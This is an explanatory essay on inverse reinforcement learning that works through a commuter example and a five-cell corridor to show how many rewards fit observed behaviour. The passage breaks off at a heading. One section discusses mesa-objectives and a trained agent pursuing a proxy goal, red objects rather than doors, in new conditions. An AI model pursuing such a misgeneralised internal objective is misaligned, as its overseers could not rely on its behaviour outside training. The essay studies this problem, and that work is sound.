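# Inferred Reward Functions and What They Say About an Agent's Behaviour in New Conditions

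## Background: inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine learning methods for inferring a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a trained program. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a literature review, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with introducing the inverse problem in 1998. By then, economists had spent decades on the closely related problem of inferring people's preferences from their choices.

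Researchers usually infer a reward function to predict what an agent will do in conditions where nobody has observed it, or to build a machine that pursues the same goal there. Both uses assume that the agent would pursue the same reward in the new conditions, and a good fit to the recorded behaviour does not establish that.

### Policies, rewards and Markov decision processes

Suppose Anna cycles to work on dry mornings and takes the bus on wet ones. This rule is her policy. Formally, a policy π gives the probability of each available action in each state. Under Anna's rule, π(cycle | dry) = 1. If this probability were 0.9, she would cycle on about nine dry mornings in ten. Her policy describes what she does but not why. Her neighbour could follow the same policy for different reasons, and a machine with no reasons also has a policy.

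A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and an agent pursues that function if the agent's actions tend to make the total large. The number need not stand for money or pleasure. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) allows for three forms. R(s) depends only on the state (Anna is at her desk by nine), R(s, a) also depends on the action (she cycles while it rains), and R(s, a, s′) also depends on the next state (she boards the bus and arrives late).

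The usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Besides the reward function, it has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor. Anna's states might combine the weather with her location, and her actions are to cycle or to take the bus. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another, such as a 0.8 chance that the bus gets her in on time. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73, times as much as the same reward now.

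With these pieces one can score a policy by its expected discounted return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over whatever chance may bring. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this score.

### Running the problem backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a Markov decision process (MDP) whose reward function is unknown and a record of an agent's behaviour in it. For example, the record could be a diary of the weather and how Anna travelled. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) defines the task as finding a reward function under which the observed behaviour could have come from an optimal policy. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) asks for the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour,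 which is a looser requirement.

If the ride takes 25 minutes in the dry and 40 in the wet, and the bus always takes 35, then a reward that subtracts one point for every minute of travel makes Anna's policy optimal. A reward for comfort also makes it optimal if she finds a dry ride more pleasant than a crowded bus and a wet ride less pleasant. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* notes that infinitely many reward functions are consistent with any such record of behaviour.

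To infer a reward from the diary, the researcher also needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how reward leads to action. The same diary can yield different rewards under different behaviour models. Suppose Anna takes the bus on one dry morning. If the researcher assumes that she always acts optimally, the bus and the bicycle must be exactly equal in reward on dry days, because otherwise she would never have taken the worse one. If the researcher assumes instead that she acts optimally only most of the time, the bus ride may be a mistake.

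In economics, this inference usually leaves out time. If a shopper can buy apples or pears at the same price and takes the apples, an observer can ascribe to her a preference for apples on the evidence of that choice. Economists call this a revealed preference. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such a preference is a state of her mind, a disposition, or only the pattern of her choices. IRL extends the idea to sequences, where an action may have no appeal in itself and make sense only as a step towards something later. For example, a person may unlock a bicycle only because she wants to ride it.

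### The behavioural objective and "perfect" IRL

People who work on AI safety became interested in IRL partly because they saw it as a way to make advanced systems safe. Rohin Shah, a researcher who had joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, recalled the reasoning on the podcast AXRP (2020). A superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximiser, so it needed the right utility function, and IRL was a natural way to provide one. Shah added that he no longer agreed with this motivation.

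That plan involves observing humans, but Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to trained machines in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training selects a system because it scores well on some objective, but the system may not have an objective of its own. They use the word "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. If training does produce an optimizer, the objective it uses in its search is its internal objective, which the paper calls a "mesa-objective".

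The behavioural objective, by contrast, is the one that the system's behaviour appears to optimise. Hubinger and colleagues define it more precisely as the objective that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) would recover. They credit the idea to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda for training agents on rewards learned from users. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the agenda uses the idea to define a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward that an agent trains on and the reward that perfect IRL would recover from the trained agent.

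Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" give identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, navigate competently to the red objects or, as Hubinger and colleagues add, fail to generalise at all. If the agent searches internally, they expect its behaviour in the new maze to follow its internal objective, because it computes its actions from that objective. They also assume that internal search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

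When the authors posted the text online, they introduced the definition by perfect IRL with the words "more formally". A commenter objected that the definition was far from formal, because it left open whether perfect IRL assumes a perfectly optimal agent or allows for biases, how to determine the action space, and how to break ties between reward functions that do equally well on the training data. The commenter objected mainly to the phrase, which made the definition seem more precise than it was. One of the authors replied that this was completely right and that they had not meant to include the phrase. The paper now reads "We can operationalize". The glossary to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* still has "Formally" before the same definition on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk.

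The concession deals with the phrase but leaves the commenter's three questions unanswered, including the one about optimality. A game-playing agent might reach the exit of each level but bump into a wall on the way. If perfect IRL assumes the agent is optimal, the recovered reward has to value bumping into walls, or at least not penalise it. If perfect IRL allows for mistakes, the reward may be for reaching the exit, and the agent is clumsy. Allowing for mistakes requires first deciding what counts as one, and a strange preference can produce exactly the same behaviour as a mistake.

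The action space matters because a choice is evidence only against the options that the agent turned down. The fact that Anna doesn't drive to work is evidence that she prefers another way of getting there only if she owns a car. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal on extending IRL beyond simple settings, criticizes researchers who want to learn human goals for often not specifying how they would turn raw observations into a record of human actions, or which actions were available. An observer may still have to choose how to describe the actions when the agent is a neural network with a defined output layer. A robot's outputs are motor commands, for example, but an observer who wants to know its objective may do better to describe its actions as picking up a cup or putting it down.

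The maze is an example of a tie, because "door" and "red thing" fit everything the agent did in training equally well. Adding data could break the tie, but the result depends on how much data "perfect" IRL is assumed to have. If it works from a finite record, ties will remain. If it works from everything the system would do in every possible situation, the tie between doors and red things disappears, but the observer then already knows what the system will do in the maze with blue doors and doesn't need a reward to predict it.

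Another commenter doubted that the contrast between behavioural and internal objectives was worth drawing. A tree behaves as if it maximised the sunlight on its leaves, and this description predicts a good deal even though the tree performs no search. But an internal objective can predict badly in new surroundings, for example when an agent plans with a learned model of its environment and the model is wrong there. One author replied that an observer who knows the internal objective at least knows to expect failures where the evaluation of the objective no longer connects properly with the rest of the system. This seems right, but it is a reason to look inside the system, and it doesn't help an observer who can see only behaviour.

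### Two readings of an inferred reward

Suppose a researcher runs IRL on Anna's diary and concludes that she wants to keep her travel time down. This conclusion could mean two things.

On the guarantee reading, the announcement implies that Anna is disposed to keep her travel time down in conditions outside the diary too, and it is false if she is not. The guarantee concerns what follows from the ascription if it is true, not how reliable IRL is, so someone could hold this reading while thinking that most inferred rewards are wrong.

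The way people ordinarily talk supports this. If Anna turned out to ignore every quicker route anyone offered her, most people would take back the statement that she wants to save time. They would hardly say that it was still true within the diary. Much engineering practice supports this too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes a method that infers a reward from ranked demonstrations and then trains a policy on it to outperform the demonstrator. The reward has to give sensible values to behaviour that the demonstrator never showed, which a summary of the demonstrations could not do.

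On the presupposition reading, IRL assumes that Anna is disposed to pursue some reward and infers only which one. That assumption can be false even when the inferred reward fits every line of the diary. Some support for this reading comes from how researchers define the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* requires that the observations could have come from an optimal policy, and behaviour can meet that requirement whatever actually produced it. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* explicitly assumes that the demonstrator has "an internal goal or intrinsic reward". Its method uses the ranked demonstrations to work out what that goal is, without testing whether there is one.

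People who hold the guarantee reading and people who hold the presupposition reading can agree on every fact about Anna but disagree about what went wrong if she fails to act as predicted. On the guarantee reading, the researcher said something false. On the presupposition reading, the researcher relied on an assumption that did not hold, and the reward may still summarize the diary correctly. The guarantee reading therefore requires the researcher to give the audience evidence for the disposition before making the ascription, while the presupposition reading allows the ascription to come first if the researcher states the assumption with it.

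The bottle cap is a problem for both readings. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any system arguably has a behavioural objective, since one can always write down a reward of 1 for doing whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. The cap is optimal for this reward in every situation it could be in. The guarantee therefore holds, but we can't use it to predict anything we didn't already need to know to write down the reward. The presupposition that a system pursues some reward is also uninformative, because it can never be false if a reward of this kind counts. Either reading is informative only if we restrict what counts as a reward.

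### From "it fits" to "she will pursue it there"

Now the city opens an express bus that takes 15 minutes in any weather and is always packed. The researcher thinks that Anna keeps her travel time down, and so predicts that she will take the bus every day, but the next morning is dry and she cycles.

The researcher may have picked the wrong reward. Comfort fitted the diary as well as speed did, and a packed bus is uncomfortable even when it is fast. The question of which reward functions the data single out is called identification.

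Anna may not be pursuing a reward at all. She may cycle whenever the street looks dry because she picked up that rule from a flatmate years ago, without ever weighing travel time or comfort. If so, she would keep following it even if the bus service changed. The question of existence is whether a policy pursues any reward, excluding trivial rewards that could be attributed even to a bottle cap.

Suppose instead that the researcher was right about the diary. At the time, Anna's job started at eight sharp, and she did count the minutes. She has since moved to an employer in the same street who does not care when she arrives, and she has stopped counting. The question of persistence is whether the same reward still governs behaviour in the new condition.

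The remaining possibility is that she wants to save time as much as ever but has not heard about the express bus, or that it was full and drove past her stop. In either case she still has the disposition, but her behaviour does not show it. This is the question of manifestation. It arises even for someone who holds the guarantee reading and has ascribed the right reward, because an agent can be disposed to pursue something without succeeding or even trying.

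The prediction failed in all of these cases, and an observer who sees only that Anna cycled on a dry morning cannot tell them apart. Further trials would help. If she switches to the express bus once somebody tells her about it, the problem was manifestation. If she keeps cycling when the bus is fast, empty and well known to her, the rule about the window becomes more likely, though a taste for fresh air could also explain her behaviour.

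The line between identification and persistence also depends on which inputs the researcher allows the reward function to take. The researcher could say that Anna's reward changed when she changed jobs, or equally that it had always been "save time if work starts at a fixed hour" and that the diary could not have revealed the condition because it covered only the old job. Allowing more inputs lets the researcher write more such changes into the reward function, which leaves fewer failures of persistence. However, each addition also increases the number of rewards that fit the diary equally well but give different predictions about the express bus.

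## How inverse reinforcement learning gets from behaviour to a reward function

Speed and comfort both fitted Anna's diary. We need to follow the researcher's calculation to find out how many other rewards would fit and which of them a longer diary could rule out.

### What goes in

A researcher who runs IRL needs a record of behaviour, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a behaviour model.

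The record of an agent's behaviour is usually a list of states and the action the agent took in each, which the researcher uses to estimate the agent's policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, skip this estimate and assume the policy is already known, as it would be with unlimited data. Any ambiguity they find would therefore remain even with more data of the same kind.

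Strictly, the transition probabilities should be the ones the agent believes in. If Anna wrongly thinks the bus takes an hour, her cycling is poor evidence of how much she values her time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the method and its counterpart in economics, describes the usual solution. The researcher assumes that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities, and estimates those probabilities from the data. Economists call this assumption rational expectations.

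Researchers often choose the discount factor instead of inferring it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) treats it as known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or data.

IRL works back from behaviour to a reward function by trial and error. The researcher proposes a reward, calculates each action's value under it, uses the behaviour model to predict a policy, compares that policy with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a standard version with two loops. The inner loop solves for the values of the actions, and the outer loop changes the reward's parameters to make the recorded actions more probable. To keep the search manageable, researchers often restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, such as travel time and number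 of changes, and search only for the weights.

### If the agent never makes a mistake

The simplest behaviour model is perfect optimality. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) which rewards are compatible with it. Write Qᵖ(s, a) for the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy p afterwards. The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, so that in every state s

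Qᵖ(s, p(s)) ≥ Qᵖ(s, a) for every action a.

If the reward depends only on the state, it is a list R with one number per state, and the condition becomes

(Pₚ − Pₐ)(I − γPₚ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here Pₚ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, Pₐ is the matrix for taking action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γPₚ)⁻¹R is the expected return from each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that action a leads to.

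A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes all policies equally good and therefore optimal. To avoid this answer, Ng and Russell limited the size of the reward and chose the one that made the agent's action better than the next-best action by the widest margin, added up over the states. This excludes the all-zero reward whenever some other reward gives a positive margin. But nothing in the record shows that the agent's real reward has this property, so preferring a wide margin is the researcher's choice.

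### A corridor with a coin

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can step left or right, and the episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a coin in cell 5 and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is 0.9.

An optimal agent always steps right. An agent that sometimes steps left would refute perfect optimality, so most researchers use a behaviour model that allows for mistakes. The commonest is Boltzmann rationality, which gives the probability of an action as

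P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. Q*(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally from then on, and the parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimality.

Let β = 10. From cell 3, a step right leaves the coin one step away, which is worth 0.9. A step left costs two extra steps before the agent gets to the coin, so it is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The agent steps right with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁷·²⁹), or 0.847. The same calculation gives the other cells:

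| Cell | Value of going right | Value of going left | Probability of going right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.870 |

The agent almost never makes a mistake in cell 2, where a step left would end the episode without the coin. In the other cells, a mistake only delays it.

A researcher who doesn't know the reward can now compare candidates. Suppose the agent has been in cell 3 a hundred times and stepped right 85 times. Under the all-zero reward, which perfect optimality could not exclude, the agent is equally likely to step left or right. This record is more than 500 billion times more probable under a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5 than under the all-zero one. A reward for reaching the left end makes the record far less probable than even the all-zero reward does.

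"Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" both give 0.847, because every episode that ends at the coin also ends at the right end. Any record from this corridor is equally probable under both. A researcher who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so after a million episodes, and can only tell them apart by observing the agent in a different setup, such as one where the coin has been moved.

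### Two explanations of the noise

Maximum causal entropy is another common model of noisy behaviour. Its agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + αH(π(· | sₜ)))],

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions, and α sets the weight of this bonus. The solution has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β, but the values now include the bonuses the agent expects to collect later. With α = 0.1, the agent in cell 3 steps right with probability 0.831 instead of 0.847, because a detour to the left gives it more steps at which to earn the bonus. Skalse and Abate justify the model with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. A traveller who sometimes misses trains may do better on the direct one, and the entropy term roughly captures this.

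Economists derived the same formula from a model called dynamic discrete choice, in which the agent makes no mistakes. At each step, every action gets an extra random amount of reward that the agent can see and the researcher can't, and the agent takes whichever action is best once that amount is included. If these amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices look random to the researcher, with exactly the probabilities given by the maximum entropy model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats the two models as the same mathematical object.

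The two accounts explain the agent's behaviour differently, though. On the economists' account, Anna takes the bus on a dry morning because of something that matters to her but isn't in the diary, such as a sore knee. On the entropy account, she puts some value on varying her route. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' account because they doubt that people care about the entropy of their policy. Both accounts predict the same choice probabilities, so those probabilities can't show which is right.

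### Rewards that fit equally well

How much do the choice probabilities reveal? With the scale of the noise fixed at 1, Rawat and Rust write the answer as

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

The probabilities give the differences between the values of actions in the same state, but not the values themselves. The agent chooses between two actions in three of the corridor's cells, so there are six rewards to find. The chance of going left is one minus the chance of going right, so there are only three independent probabilities, one for each cell's two unknown rewards.

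Skalse and Abate show that, under both noisy models, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if some combination of potential shaping and redistribution over successor states turns one into the other.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ when it enters a state and loses Φ when it leaves, one step later. After discounting, the two amounts cancel. Over a whole episode, only −Φ at the starting state remains (if the potential is zero where the episode ends), and the agent can't change where it started.

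If Φ is 1 in cell 4 of the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the agent gets 0.9 for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4, loses 1 for stepping back, and gets nothing for reaching the coin. Its values in cell 3 are still 0.9 for stepping right and 0.729 for stepping left, so it still steps right with probability 0.847. A researcher who found this reward might conclude that the agent wants to be next to the coin and doesn't care about having it.

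Rewards that differ by potential shaping have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, provided that the discount factor stays the same, because the cancellation doesn't depend on those probabilities. Skalse and Abate credit this result to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

Redistribution over successor states changes the reward for each outcome of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the floor is slippery, so an agent in cell 4 that tries to step right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips and stays where it is. A reward of 1 for arriving averages 0.8 per attempt. A reward of 4 for slipping and nothing for arriving also averages 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so an agent rewarded for slipping would behave exactly like one rewarded for reaching the coin.

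If somebody dries the floor, the agent rewarded for arriving can expect 1 per attempt and the agent rewarded for slipping can expect nothing, so the two now have different optimal policies. Redistributing reward between outcomes preserves behaviour only under the dynamics that the researcher observed. The reward for an impossible transition can also take any value, since an outcome with probability zero doesn't affect the average.

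Rawat and Rust write that rewards which differ by potential shaping can lead to different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. This seems to contradict the result about potential shaping because they define the reward differently. Economists usually make the reward depend only on the state and the action, so they replace Φ(s′) with its average over the next states, calculated with the old transition probabilities. That average is wrong when the probabilities change. In Skalse and Abate's terms, Rawat and Rust have combined potential shaping with redistribution, and it is the redistribution that can change the behaviour.

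The tie between rewarding the coin and rewarding the right end is different. If the state description lists only the five cells, the two rewards are the same function, which gives 1 for entering cell 5. They become different functions only if the description also includes the coin's position, and then they disagree only in states that never occur in this corridor. Skalse and Abate assume that the agent can reach every state, and note that unreachable states can simply be deleted. Their results therefore don't cover ties like this one, which add to the ambiguity they measure.

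Assuming perfect optimality leaves the reward more ambiguous than assuming either noisy model. Suppose that the agent also gets 0.5 for reaching the left end. The best policy is still to go right from every cell, since going right from cell 2 is worth 0.81. An agent that never errs would therefore behave the same with or without this extra reward. A Boltzmann agent would step left from cell 2 in about 4% of cases instead of 0.03%, which a researcher could detect with enough data. The frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward the agent loses by making it. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that the noisy models determine how the reward ranks all possible policies in the observed environment, while perfect optimality, in all but the very smallest environments, determines at most which policies are best. Even that requires seeing every optimal action, because if two actions are equally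 good and the agent only ever takes one, the researcher can't tell that the other was just as good.

### Making the reward unique

A researcher who needs a single reward can add a rule, called a normalisation, that picks one from the set. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why one restriction per state is enough to remove the ambiguity. When the reward depends only on state and action, the rewards that fit a noisy policy differ only by a potential, which is one free number per state.

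The classical restriction fixes the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, usually at zero. John Rust used it in the 1980s to study when to replace an engine. Another restriction requires the rewards of all actions in a state to add up to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues cover both with a more general rule, which fixes the average reward in each state under a policy the researcher chooses.

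Applied to the Boltzmann agent in the original corridor, with its dry floor, these rules give the following rewards for a step left and a step right:

| Rule | Cell 2 (left, right) | Cell 3 (left, right) | Cell 4 (left, right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Going left earns 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Going right earns 0 | −0.81, 0 | −0.171, 0 | −0.19, 0 |
| The two add up to 0 | −0.17, 0.17 | −0.225, 0.225 | −0.33, 0.33 |

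All three rows give exactly the probabilities in the earlier table, but they describe very different goals. The top row rewards the agent for getting the coin. The middle row penalises it for going left and gives it nothing for the coin, and the bottom row rewards it for every step to the right. The top row matches the reward we started with only because going left earned nothing in that reward.

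Rawat and Rust call the choice of anchor "far from innocuous". If the anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though they fit the observed behaviour perfectly, and predictions for a changed environment may be wrong too. Sometimes a researcher has independent grounds for an anchor. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that staying out of a market earns nothing. Without such grounds, using an anchor to make the estimate unique lets researchers compare their results, but it doesn't bring them closer to the agent's own reward.

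Some conclusions don't need a normalisation. Potential shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the difference in return between two policies is the same under every reward in the set, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor don't change. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to estimate how much better one policy is than another without deciding which reward is correct.

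### When an assumption is slightly wrong

So far the researcher has used the correct behaviour model, discount factor and dynamics, but these are never exactly correct for people. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong each can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

In their set-up, the agent has a true reward R and produces behaviour g(R). The researcher believes that behaviour comes from a different rule f, and so settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The researcher's model is robust to the error if every such R′ is equivalent to R, whatever R is. They also require that f could produce any policy that g produces, and that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct. "Equivalent" can mean that both rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Their exact conditions are:

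| The researcher assumes | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect optimality | No error is tolerable | No error is tolerable |
| Boltzmann rationality | The agent takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | The agent is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | The agent maximises causal entropy, with any α |

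The Boltzmann model works fairly well even when its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the agent takes the best step 60% of the time in every cell, however much is at stake. This isn't Boltzmann behaviour, but the researcher still infers a reward under which that step is best in every cell. Getting β wrong is also harmless, because it only rescales the reward. A reward of 1 with β = 10 gives the same behaviour as a reward of 10 with β = 1. Assuming perfect optimality works worst, because the researcher then treats every action the agent chooses as a best one, so a single slip changes the inferred reward.

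Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They show that if either assumption is even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 on the error in the inferred reward can hold in general. Two rewards at a distance of 0.5 are almost unrelated. The result covers all three standard behaviour models and most other possible models, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.

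The corridor shows how such a small error can matter so much. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.9 and the researcher assumes 0.89. Take any reward function that fits under 0.89, and add −890 for stepping from cell 3 to cell 2 and +1,000 for stepping out of cell 2 in either direction. This is potential shaping, so the new reward function fits exactly as well under 0.89, where the additions for a trip from cell 3 to cell 2 and back total −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0. But for an agent that discounts at 0.9, they total −890 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, ten times as much as the coin. Its best policy under the inferred reward is to walk back and forth between cells 2 and 3 for ever.

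The main reason to be cautious about the theorem is that it concerns the worst reward that fits. No sensible researcher would report that reward, and an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would never return it. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behaviour models led to large errors but better models reduced them. Still, the theorem shows that fitting the behaviour isn't enough to rule out such a reward. Ruling it out takes the preference for small rewards, which is another assumption about the agent.

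Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any continuous behaviour model, a tiny change in the observed policy can change the inferred reward almost completely. But the proof relies on rewards close to zero. If the coin is worth 0.001 instead of 1, the agent steps right from cell 3 with probability 0.5004. If the same small reward is at the left end instead, that probability is 0.4996. It would take over a million visits to cell 3 to tell the two agents apart. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such small rewards may be unlikely in practice, and suggest excluding them by setting a minimum size.

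### When the record leaves something out

The agent may also have seen something that the researcher has no record of. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the hospital's data don't include blood pressure. Ordinary IRL may then infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

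The data fit this conclusion and the truth equally well. Benac and colleagues say that choosing between them depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more. They trust the doctors, and ask how much information would have to be missing for all the decisions to look close to optimal.

Their method first fits one reward to all the patients using only the recorded observations. It then keeps that reward fixed and, for each patient's course of treatment, looks for the smallest adjustment that brings the predicted decisions close enough to the real ones. It looks for the smallest because a large enough adjustment could encode everything the doctor did, and so explain any record. They tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of cancer treatment and data from intensive care, and report that it can recover adjustments in proportion to the amount of missing information,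 though not the information itself. A large adjustment may mean that information is missing, but it could equally mean that the doctors are less expert than the method assumes.

A variable the researcher can't observe causes a further problem if it also affects the outcome. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a driver who reacts to the braking of the car in front, which the researcher can't see. The braking affects both the driver's actions and the distance between the cars. In the recorded data, slowing down might coincide with short distances and so appear to cause them. Even a researcher who knows that the driver wants to keep a distance can then derive a policy that does worse than the driver, because the estimated effects of the actions are wrong.

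### What comes out

IRL outputs a set of rewards that depends on the behaviour model, the discount factor, the dynamics and what the researcher recorded. For the corridor, the set includes separate rewards for the coin, the right end, standing next to the coin and not going left.

If the researcher only wants to compare policies in the same corridor, it doesn't matter which of these reward functions they pick. Large applications can also do well under similar conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The system did not have to find the one true reward for its recommendations to improve route quality by 16 to 24%.

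The choice of reward function matters once someone treats it as a statement about the agent. If we read that statement as a guarantee, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right end" imply different behaviour in other corridors, and a researcher who claims either one has gone beyond the data.

The set is also never empty under the maximum entropy model, as long as the policy gives every action some chance, because the logarithm of the policy is a reward that fits perfectly (Rawat and Rust; van der Laan and colleagues). With α = 1, an agent that steps right from cell 3 with probability 0.831 fits a reward of log 0.831, or −0.185, for going right and log 0.169, or −1.78, for going left. Like the trivial reward for the bottle cap, this one exists whether the agent wants something or only follows a habit, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent pursues any reward.

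## Whether the policy pursues any reward at all

The trivial reward for the bottle cap also fits any agent that always takes the same action in the same state. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as

Rπ(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise,

where π(s) is the action the agent takes in state s. If the agent in the corridor always steps right, it earns 1 for every step to the right.

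Under this reward, an agent that considers only the next step will follow π, but an agent that plans ahead may not, because reaching cell 5 ends the episode and prevents any further reward. From cell 4, stepping right earns 1 in total, while walking back and forth between cells 3 and 4 for ever earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the problem by pairing Rπ with an agent that considers only the next reward. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step also works. Each step that follows π then earns 0 and each step that departs from it earns −1, so no policy can beat π, however far ahead the agent plans.

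As with the bottle cap, the guarantee that comes with this reward holds in every condition but predicts nothing, because nobody can work out what reward Rπ assigns in a new corridor without first finding out what the agent does there. With "reach the coin", by contrast, a researcher can look at a corridor the agent has never entered, see where the coin is and predict which way the agent will go, and the prediction may turn out wrong.

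Any test for goals therefore has to exclude Rπ. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, mention basing the reward on variables other than the agent's actions, or penalising complicated rewards. The first method works only if the state doesn't record what the agent has just done, since the reward could otherwise depend on the action through the state. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. This excludes Rπ, because it gives a reward at every step.

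### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Researchers who run IRL normally assume a behaviour model. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without one. They have people in mind, whose mistakes are often systematic and not just noise. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The pair fits an agent with policy π if p(R) = π.

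Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward there is a planner that makes the two fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. For the agent that always steps right, three of the many fitting pairs are:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: takes the action with the highest value | 1 for the coin | The agent wants the coin and acts sensibly |
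| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest value | −1 for the coin | The agent wants to avoid the coin and always does the worst thing |
| Indifferent: steps right whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The agent wants nothing |

The anti-rational pair (−p, −R) fits the policy π because the two reversals, of the planner and the reward, cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

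Moving the coin would not separate the rational agent from the anti-rational one, because both go to the coin wherever it is. If the agent follows the coin to the left, the observer can replace the indifferent planner with another that outputs the policy of following the coin and still ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

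The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, but it matters to anyone acting on the agent's behalf. A helper would bring the coin closer if it thought the agent wanted the coin, and take it away if it thought the agent hated it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward consistent with the agent's behaviour by which the result falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

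### Why the simplest pair is no better

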